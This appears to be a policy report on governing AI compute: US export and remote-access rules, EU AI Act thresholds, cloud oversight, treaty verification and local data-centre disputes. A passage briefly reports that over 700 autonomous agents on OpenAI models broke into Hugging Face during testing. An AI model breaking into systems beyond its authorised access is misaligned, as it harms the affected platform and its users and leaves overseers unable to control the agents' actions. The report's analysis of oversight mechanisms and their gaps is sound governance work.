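A company that can neither buy nor rent chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in the same week as the Diffusion Rule, had already tightened this route. Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the designer is from China, from one of the five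 newly controlled countries, or from certain other countries. Generally, the designer itself must now have approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for some Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorised and need separate approval, although the rule is not aimed at Israel.

### What 12 million TPP allows

The new rule's limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. With the assumptions used earlier for a gigawatt site (1.4 kilowatts per chip, 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed), a 90-day training run works out like this:

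- 760 × 1.4 kW ≈ 1,060 kW, or about 1 megawatt
- 760 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second
- 90 days = 7,776,000 seconds
- 3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount of training compute at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or four of its GB300 cabinets, are enough to exceed it.

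The limit is low compared with earlier policy. In May 2025, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, about ten times the power of a site at the new limit. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was also more than twice as large as the new limit. That comparison is inexact because the allowance counted chips shipped to one customer in a year, whereas the new rule counts all the compute that restricted-country companies can access at a site.

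The 12 million TPP threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training without a licence, but not to prevent training a fairly strong model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have nearly the same computing speed for this work as H100s. At that rate, 760 chips would need about five months. V3 was released in December 2024 and is no longer at the frontier, and the 2.8 million figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

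The limit also allows the use of models that someone else has trained. If one copy needs 24 to 36 chips, 760 chips could run 21 to 31 copies at once. That is too few for a popular consumer service but could be plenty for a military planning staff or a team of hackers. BIS gives cyber-espionage and weapons development as reasons for the rule, but even a lower limit might not prevent some of that work.

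A company in China may now receive a licence to buy tens of thousands of H200s, yet its supplier in Malaysia needs a licence to rent it 760 H100s. The two policies are consistent only in that US officials decide each case individually. The text of the rules does not indicate how often they will approve a licence, so exporters cannot use it to predict their chances, and analysts cannot use it to estimate how much compute the rules deny to China.

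### Congress and the limits of BIS's authority

BIS may not have the power to restrict the rental of computing time abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time is a service, often provided by a foreign company to a foreign customer. BIS tries to stay within the law by regulating the chips and treating a change in their use as a transfer. But it had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

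The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. A court could strike down the main control on remote access if it found that BIS had exceeded its authority. The licence requirement for the five countries would be much less vulnerable because it covers ordinary shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce their own rules this way, and WilmerHale takes the wording as evidence that officials also disagreed about whether to issue it. Companies will want to know how eagerly BIS plans to enforce a rule that other departments wrote.

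In early December 2026, Congress also had three related bills before it:

- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would treat sales of advanced chips to China somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving them, and Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. The bill is a response to the H200 decision. Its weakness is that a president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.
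- The **Chip Security Act** would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location.
- The **MATCH Act** concerns the machines that make chips. It would press allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to match US restrictions on sales and servicing in China, and would extend US controls to their companies if they did not.

The annual defence bill is an obvious way to pass these proposals, since Congress enacted the 2018 export control law as part of one. Any bill that Congress has not passed, separately or within the defence bill, lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

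### Lost sales and a stronger Huawei

Chip companies have opposed broad controls from the start. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the US industry's trade body, filed comments on the October 2022 rule in January 2023. When BIS tightened the rule later that year, the association warned that broad unilateral controls could harm American companies without improving security, because foreign customers would turn to other suppliers. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration.

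The lost sales are real, but every export control costs someone sales, so that alone is not enough reason to abandon a security policy. The industry's better argument is that the controls help Huawei. Chinese AI companies once preferred Nvidia's chips and wrote their software for them. If they cannot rely on Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and adapt their software, and Huawei can spend the income on better chips. The United States would then have created a competitor it could not cut off and lost the leverage that comes from China's dependence.

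Supporters reply that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, not customers. It cannot use TSMC's most advanced factories, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's best machines. A company that can already sell every chip it makes gains little when a competitor leaves the market. The small size of Huawei's Horinger data centre compared with Colossus 2 fits this explanation, though one site is weak evidence of the company's total output. China also had strong reasons to develop its own chips before October 2022, and it would probably have continued even with unlimited access to Nvidia's.

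This reply depends more on equipment controls than on chip controls. If Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips in quantity, Huawei will need the customers that the chip controls have left to it. Supporters of denying chips therefore have good reason to care about the MATCH Act. From the beginning, lawyers writing for Mondaq expected the long-term effect of the 2022 rules to depend largely on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones.

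The H200 decision partly tested the industry's position by reopening the market for a good chip, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Beijing may have been holding back purchases to protect Huawei, in which case relaxing the controls no longer restores the dependence that Huang wants to preserve. If the American conditions were the obstacle, looser terms might still win customers back.

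The November rule could help Huawei sell chips outside China. A data centre in Southeast Asia that wants a large Chinese tenant could avoid US licences by installing Ascend chips. The 2025 warning about using those chips is meant to discourage this, but BIS would have to enforce it against foreign companies that may buy nothing from the United States. Huawei's production is also short, so any chips it exports leave fewer for developers in China.

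## The case for using compute as a point of oversight

US export controls depend on who the customer is. A supplier needs a licence to equip a foreign data centre that rents 800 H100s to a company from Shanghai, but the same controls let an American company use 800,000 at home for any model. Advocates of using compute as a point of oversight think this misses much of the danger, because a model can do harm wherever it is developed. They accept large data centres, and some welcome them, provided that an authority can see what the biggest training runs are for and attach conditions to them. They want these rules to apply to every developer, including domestic ones.

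Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compute is a useful point of oversight because developers can estimate it before a training run begins. Regulators would prefer to judge a model by its abilities, but its developer often discovers these only after training, or even after release. A regulator would also need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous clusters. Belfield concedes that it would be much weaker if developers learned to train these models on less compute or on scattered machines.

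ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports a recent example. In July 2026, more than 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Export controls do not prevent accidents like this at a leading domestic developer.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure:

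1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute. It may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%.
2. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for training to finish.
3. The developer may argue that the model is not really among the most advanced. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

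The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

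These rules apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. They cover a model trained in Texas if its developer sells access to it in Lisbon, but they don't cover a model that its developer keeps out of the EU, however large it is.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

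The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

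On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

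On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, told ECO and other journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

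Her account suggests that officials can use a threshold to decide which companies to question, but must still rely on those companies for the answers. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) calls on the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims, including how much compute they used.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea also uses 10²⁶ FLOP for the risk management duties in its AI Basic Act, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*. That law took effect in January 2026, and enforcement will be phased in from 2027.

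### A worked example

Suppose a Californian start-up rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days to train one model, which it will sell both at home and in Europe. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier calculations:

- 20,000 × 8,640,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

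The guidelines use 50% in their H100 example. They also count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can run up to twice as many operations in the same rental.

| Number format | At 40% of peak | At 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

All four totals are well above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the slowest rate, the start-up would pass it on the fifteenth day, but the two weeks it has to notify the Commission start earlier, when it plans the run and can foresee the total. It must then meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. If its turnover is below €500 million, it can be fined at most €15 million.

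In California, the start-up's duties under SB 53 depend on the number format used in training. A 16-bit run stays below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the start-up has no duties for this model. An 8-bit run would exceed that threshold, and the law as enacted in 2025 would then require the start-up to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model that starts below the threshold can still cross it.

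### Cloud providers as intermediaries

The start-up in this example rents its chips, so its cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long. Those are two of the four numbers in the Commission's formula, and the provider has them without reading any of the customer's data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving cloud companies a legal role of this kind, much as governments already require banks to check their customers and airlines to keep passenger records. They describe four tasks:

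- **Securing:** protect model weights and data centres from theft and attack.
- **Keeping records:** store basic information about who used how much compute.
- **Verifying:** check customers' identities and whether their reports match their use of the chips.
- **Enforcing:** limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues think providers could already use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate the size of the training. Without access to a customer's code, providers could not confirm what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their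 work.

The United States started building such a system but stopped. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners trained large models. It also required reports on clusters that had fast enough networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule, and that September it proposed quarterly reports on large models and clusters. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either proposal became final. The customer identification proposal also drew on an order from 2021, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis.

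Even if this system had been in force, it would have missed the start-up. The start-up's 20,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is a fifth of the reporting level. The customer checks applied only to foreigners. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to domestic customers who use compute on a frontier scale, as a government concerned about accidents would have to do. The November 2026 rule has revived customer checks for chip exports, but these are meant to find companies from restricted countries, not dangerous training runs.

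A customer can evade cloud oversight by dividing a training run among several companies, as money launderers divide deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Better records at a single provider would not fix this. If the start-up rented 2,000 chips from each of ten providers, each provider would see less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Splitting a run this way used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models have at most 10 billion weights, which is still small compared with frontier models.

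The other weakness is that some developers own their data centres. SpaceXAI, Meta and Google can each train on their own chips, so each would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use. But a separate provider can report a client, lose its business and still survive, whereas an in-house provider would be reporting its own employer. Government inspectors or outside auditors would have to do more of the checking at these companies.

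A "compute quota" would address the splitting problem by applying to the user instead of the site. The Korea Economic Institute paper, by the trade compliance specialist ChangHee Kim, defines it as the AI compute that one actor consumes over time. Officials would decide how much each actor may use, for what purpose and over what period. A team that runs 100 chips for six months uses about 90 times as many chip-hours as one that tests them for two days, though both have the same hardware. Kim proposes setting different ceilings for public research institutes and for commercial or state-linked users, and trying the system in a few high-risk areas first.

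The paper gives no figures for the ceilings. It also notes that capability depends on data, engineering skill and model design, so a quota makes most sense where long access to powerful chips is closely linked to frontier training. Enforcing a quota would require adding up each customer's use across all providers and under all its company names, and no record of this exists. The proposal also covers only the United States and South Korea, so a user could look for chips elsewhere.

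### Verification between states

A government can order its own cloud companies to keep records, but not those in a rival country, so an international limit on training would need other ways to catch cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three problems. Inspectors must prevent violations at the sites they monitor, make sure that new chips go only to such sites, and find existing chips that a state has hidden.

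Their paper compares eight proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of these would forbid training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Supporters of an agreement therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 on what it should prohibit.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could handle monitored sites with current technology, because in the worst case they could cut the power. They are similarly confident about new chips, because so few factories make them that governments could track or halt production. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether states would agree to these measures.

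Ansari is more cautious about the tools that would let permitted work continue under supervision. The paper rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the main ones for an agreement between states:

| Mechanism | What it would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Let inspectors count chips and examine equipment | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | Reveal large, steady electricity use | Ready now for rough detection |
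| Chip registry | Follow each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Confirm roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a model, by replaying samples of the run | Needs research and development |
| Remote off switch | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development |
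| Joint approval by several states | Block a training run until all have signed | Speculative |

The mechanisms that are ready reveal little about what a data centre is computing. Power monitoring, for example, cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation. On-chip metering would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then it may be too late for a few governments to insist on metering.

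Ansari holds the tools to the same standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that cheating should leave evidence but need not be impossible. A state with a specialist laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands without leaving traces would be much harder. A flaw inserted at the factory would be more serious because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest of the three problems. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. At that size, the cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single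 test of image-recognition software, which found every site in its sample above that size but missed all the smaller ones.

These sizes matter because the chips could reach the compute thresholds in existing and proposed rules. On the assumptions used for the start-up's 16-bit run, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and reach 10²⁶ in just under ten months. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the strictest proposed ban, set at 10²⁴ FLOP, in about a month. A state that deliberately concealed its site could run more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

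Sales records make it easier to find AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a large number, but the chips would be far less useful if scattered among many owners.

A treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP looks much easier to verify than one with a limit of 10²⁴. To exceed the higher limit, a state would need a large site or several years, and either would make it more likely to be caught.

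### From domestic licences to an international agency

Belfield describes four institutions that could apply these mechanisms, each building on national regulation:

- **Domestic licensing.** Developers would first tell their government about a planned frontier run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Regulators could delay a model's release until independent testers were satisfied.
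- **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also promotes civilian nuclear power, it would have two jobs. It would check that each country enforced common safeguards, and it would help members to share the benefits of AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.
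- **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together, at a small number of heavily protected sites.

The plan depends on access to chips as an incentive to accept oversight. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to assemble a large cluster, and a country that refused inspection could not buy one. States make a similar bargain when they accept nuclear safeguards and receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

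Belfield expected construction to take years or decades, starting from measures that existed in September 2024. The most important US measure, Biden's order, was revoked four months later. Washington still bargains with chips, but in recent deals it has used them to obtain investment, a share of sales and protection against diversion. The published terms do not require the buyer to regulate its own frontier developers. The allied project faces another obstacle because the leading US companies already have large sites of their own and would have to give up control of their most valuable work.

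Two agreements in September 2026 moved a little way towards these ideas. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An outside auditor could check compute records that regulators currently accept without checking. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could leave if it found the auditor inconvenient. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign.

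Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help each government avoid mistaking an accident in the other country for an attack. The channel gives neither side a right to inspect anything, but it is useful to supporters of verification because the two countries with most of the relevant compute now have somewhere to negotiate such a right.

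The EU is pressing for a wider pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk. European officials hope that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will make such a pact more likely. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter on verification also asks European leaders to support.

### Efficient models below the threshold

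The most common criticism of compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Egan reports that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. This problem has already arisen with DeepSeek's V3. The company reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40% of peak speed, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both estimates put V3, one of the strongest Chinese models of its time, below the EU threshold.

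A developer can also exploit the counting rules. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The European Commission does not require a developer to count the parent's training compute towards the distilled model's total. A developer could therefore train a parent above 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it off the market, and sell a distilled model that is nearly as capable but officially below the threshold. Ansari points to this loophole and to fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute and can still add dangerous abilities.

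Supporters reply that a threshold only needs to be a rough filter that identifies models that deserve scrutiny and spares small developers the cost. A regulator can then use capability tests to correct the threshold's mistakes. To allow such corrections, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold and change the threshold without a new law. The Act also defines the most advanced models by comparison with their contemporaries, so the standard rises as the field advances.

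This is a good answer for models whose abilities are public. A model that its developer keeps private is harder to catch, because officials would first have to know that it exists. Adjusting the threshold is also difficult. Some researchers want the EU to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, because more and more models exceed 10²⁵ and most of them are no longer at the frontier. Others want lower limits because small models are becoming more dangerous. A single threshold cannot serve both aims, so thresholds are better suited to finding the next frontier model than to controlling capabilities that several developers already have.

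### Compute spent on running models

Thresholds in current law are based on training compute and largely exclude inference. But a developer can make a finished model more capable, without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer, generate many answers and choose the best, or run as hundreds of agents at once. The Hugging Face attack took place while the models were running, so a report on their training compute would not have revealed it.

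The EU's rules partly meet this objection. Compute determines which models come under the strictest duties, but those duties last for the model's whole life, including risk assessment and incident reporting after release. The Commission also counts some inference compute as training compute, such as that used to generate private training data. Apart from the EU rules, a cloud provider can see heavy use of its chips whether or not the customer is training a model, and a compute quota would cover both training and other uses.

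A model below the threshold still avoids the duties, no matter how many copies people run. Quotas on inference would cover such models but would also affect far more customers. Heavy inference usually means only that a service is popular, and chip-hour counts don't show whether the user is running a translation service or a group of hacking agents. Ansari finds that researchers have yet to produce a full plan for overseeing inference. For now, incident reports and tests of how models behave as agents seem more useful than another limit on FLOP.

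### Privacy and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues, who support many forms of compute governance, warn that a register of every advanced chip and its user could expose commercial secrets and personal information, and that an oppressive government could misuse it. Licensing also favours companies that can afford lawyers, and established developers might press for rules that keep competitors out. A foreign ministry might avoid American cloud companies if it thought they reported its activities to the US government.

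Much of the oversight supporters want would reveal fairly little. Heim and colleagues would limit routine records to information that providers mostly collect already, such as the customer's identity and the number of chip-hours. Belfield mentions a scheme in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy, perhaps on an undeclared run, but reveals nothing about the work. High thresholds also exempt most researchers and businesses.

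However, protecting privacy makes cheating harder to detect. An auditor who knows only that a chip is busy cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model. Chips could in principle produce encrypted proof of what they had computed, but Ansari notes that the relevant feature on Nvidia's H100 does not yet work across many chips, which a frontier training run would require.

Remote off switches raise a harder political problem than record keeping. Whoever controlled them could cut off computing for another country's hospitals and ministries as well as its training runs. Governments that are paying for sovereign compute to avoid a foreign cut-off have little reason to buy chips with a remote off switch. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch. That would protect a country from a hostile US government acting alone, but Ansari found no detailed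 design for such an arrangement.

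## The case that the security argument is overstated

Supporters of compute oversight accept large data centres as long as an authority can attach conditions to them. Other critics object to building them at all, or to the reasons companies give for doing so. Some accuse developers of using national security to escape laws that bind everyone else. Residents near the sites complain about the power, water and land that data centres use, burdens they would bear whatever the centres were for. Some people fear AI itself more than falling behind in it, and think the buildout makes a disaster more likely by speeding up a race.

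People often raise these complaints at the same protest, but the complaints need different remedies. A developer that builds its own power plant may satisfy people worried about their electricity bills, but not those worried about the race.

### Stratos and Utah's military authority

In spring 2026 the investor Kevin O'Leary, of the television show *Shark Tank*, wore a "Utah National Security" hat in news interviews to promote Stratos, his planned data centre north of the Great Salt Lake. He told one panel that the project "shows the Chinese and the rest of the world we're not messing around", according to KUER's *Why ‘Utah National Security’ is a big data center talking point* (2026).

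Stratos is a good test of the first complaint because its security claim came with a legal exemption. Utah created the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) in 2007 to support development near military bases. Lawmakers have since let it oversee large projects elsewhere (UPR, *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project*, 2026). On 24 April 2026 MIDA's board approved a project area for Stratos on about 40,000 acres of private land. Under section 63H-1-202 of the Utah Code, "land within a project area is not subject to" the county land-use act, or to local ordinances on matters such as land use, health and business licences.

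The official reason for the Stratos Project is defence. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* says the under secretary of the Air Force asked MIDA to find places for independent energy and computing power.

The exemption removed less of the county's control than its wording suggests. Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* points out that the land had no zoning before, so the commissioners thought they would have little leverage without a formal agreement. The plan also needed the county's consent, which the commissioners gave on 4 May. The developer still needs state permits for air pollution and discharges into water.

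In return, the builder accepted mostly local conditions. The Military Installation Development Authority's *MIDA Loan Approval Committee Meeting DRAFT Minutes* (2026) mention rules on noise and keeping the night sky dark. The governor's office lists further promises, including on-site power, a projected 2,000 permanent jobs and $16.2 million up front for the county. Neither document mentions a duty to reserve capacity for the armed forces, screen customers or protect AI models from theft. The minutes are only a summary, so the development agreement may contain such a duty. MIDA could have charged the data centre a local energy tax of up to 6%, but set it at 0.5% to keep the project competitive with other states.

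The clearest military benefit of the Stratos project is tax revenue. FOX 13's *Here are the ties between the Stratos data center and the U.S. military* found that MIDA would spend some of this revenue on buildings for the Utah National Guard, such as a new armory and a helicopter hangar. The money could help the Guard, but it could come from any large taxpayer. The project's backers also hope the military or defence contractors will become customers. Jerry Stevenson, a state senator on MIDA's board, said in August that the military was "very interested" in Utah data centres for some of its needs, according to KPCW's *MIDA moves cautiously as governor calls for reform* (2026).

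The Institute for Progress wanted to trade faster permits for much stronger protection against theft. Utah has offered a developer some of that speed, but the published conditions include nothing like the protection. Even some state leaders are uneasy. In August, Governor Spencer Cox called for "major reform" of MIDA and spoke of "mission creep". State senator Brady Brammer told FOX 13 that he would propose closer military ties for MIDA projects, though he does not want to stop this one. In November, the speaker of the Utah House said that MIDA should not decide on new data centres, according to KSL's *A 'huge mistake'*.

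### Turbines in Mississippi

The national security argument has been less successful in federal court. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power Colossus 2 in nearby Memphis, the largest AI data centre now operating. The NAACP argues that the company never got the air permits it needed under the Clean Air Act. State officials had told the company it didn't need permits because the turbines sit on trailers and are "temporary" and "mobile", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

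The company had 57 turbines in place by mid-May. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration defends Musk's xAI data centers in court* cites an estimate that they could emit 5,300 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which worsen asthma. That would make the plant the region's largest source of the pollutant. The estimate is of potential, not measured, emissions and comes from a former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official who is an expert witness in the lawsuit.

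In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data centre "critical to the economy" and the US military. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, called this a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" from pollution law (Associated Press, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*, 2026). As evidence, the government had a statement from the Pentagon's chief AI officer that the military uses a version of the company's Grok model for targeting and intelligence.

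Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that "the Court does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that on 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan.

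The judge did not decide whether the armed forces need Colossus 2. The armed forces evidently use the company's models, but running those models for them probably takes only a small part of such a large site, and the government was trying to protect the whole power plant from the lawsuit. David Uhlmann, who led EPA enforcement under Joe Biden, told Hindustan Times that a government win would let any administration block citizens' lawsuits against projects it favoured. A Justice Department spokesman answered that enforcing environmental law always requires officials to weigh public interests, including national security.

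The company still had its power supply at the time of these rulings. Mississippi had given it another five months to run some of the temporary turbines, and Brown had not yet decided whether to order a halt. The state's reading of the permit rules and the pace of the court gave the company that time, more than the security argument did.

David Deptula, the retired general who warned that a shortage of compute could be catastrophic, offers the best reply to these critics. He argues that China is catching up quickly in data centres and has shown that it can mobilise its industry to build them. If he is right, the United States needs more capacity, but that would not by itself justify exempting a particular site from a zoning vote or an air permit. His case would be stronger if officials stated how much of each site the military would use. Security claims are also harder to credit when Donald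 Trump, as Ma notes, has described even his White House ballroom as crucial to national security.

### Power bills, water and land

People can oppose a nearby data centre without taking a view on China. Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction. In WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), residents said they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and heavy water use, and complained that officials had told them too little about the projects.

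A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. If demand on a grid grows faster than supply, the wholesale price goes up for every buyer. A utility may also build lines and substations for the new site and spread the cost over all its customers, unless regulators make the developer pay. But a data centre can also lower other people's bills if it pays its full share, because it then helps cover the grid's fixed costs.

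Campaigners' evidence on energy prices is weak. WVXU's environment reporter says data centres are driving up energy costs across Ohio, and one respondent to a national survey claimed that local prices had more than doubled since a data centre arrived. Neither account separates the effect of data centres from other causes, such as fuel prices and repairs to old power lines. The size of the effect also depends on how much spare capacity a region has and who pays for new equipment, so a household in Ohio could learn very little from a national average.

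Developers and politicians have responded with offers to pay. The White House has a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, meant to keep the cost of new power plants and grid upgrades off other customers' bills. According to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced its own pledge after the November elections to avoid adding strain to local power and water systems. Residents cannot enforce a voluntary pledge, but a state could turn its terms into law.

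Stratos would generate all its own power, which the governor's office says will keep residents' bills from rising. That may well be true, but generating power on site also brings a power plant's pollution to their neighbourhood, as the turbines in Southaven show.

Water is the other main dispute at Stratos. The governor's office says that a sealed cooling system would reuse its water and that the project would consume less than the farms and ranches do now. Opponents filed nearly 4,000 formal protests against the first application for water rights. The developer withdrew that application in May and planned to submit another, so opponents will have to file their protests again. They will also face a law passed this year that critics say narrows what the state engineer may consider.

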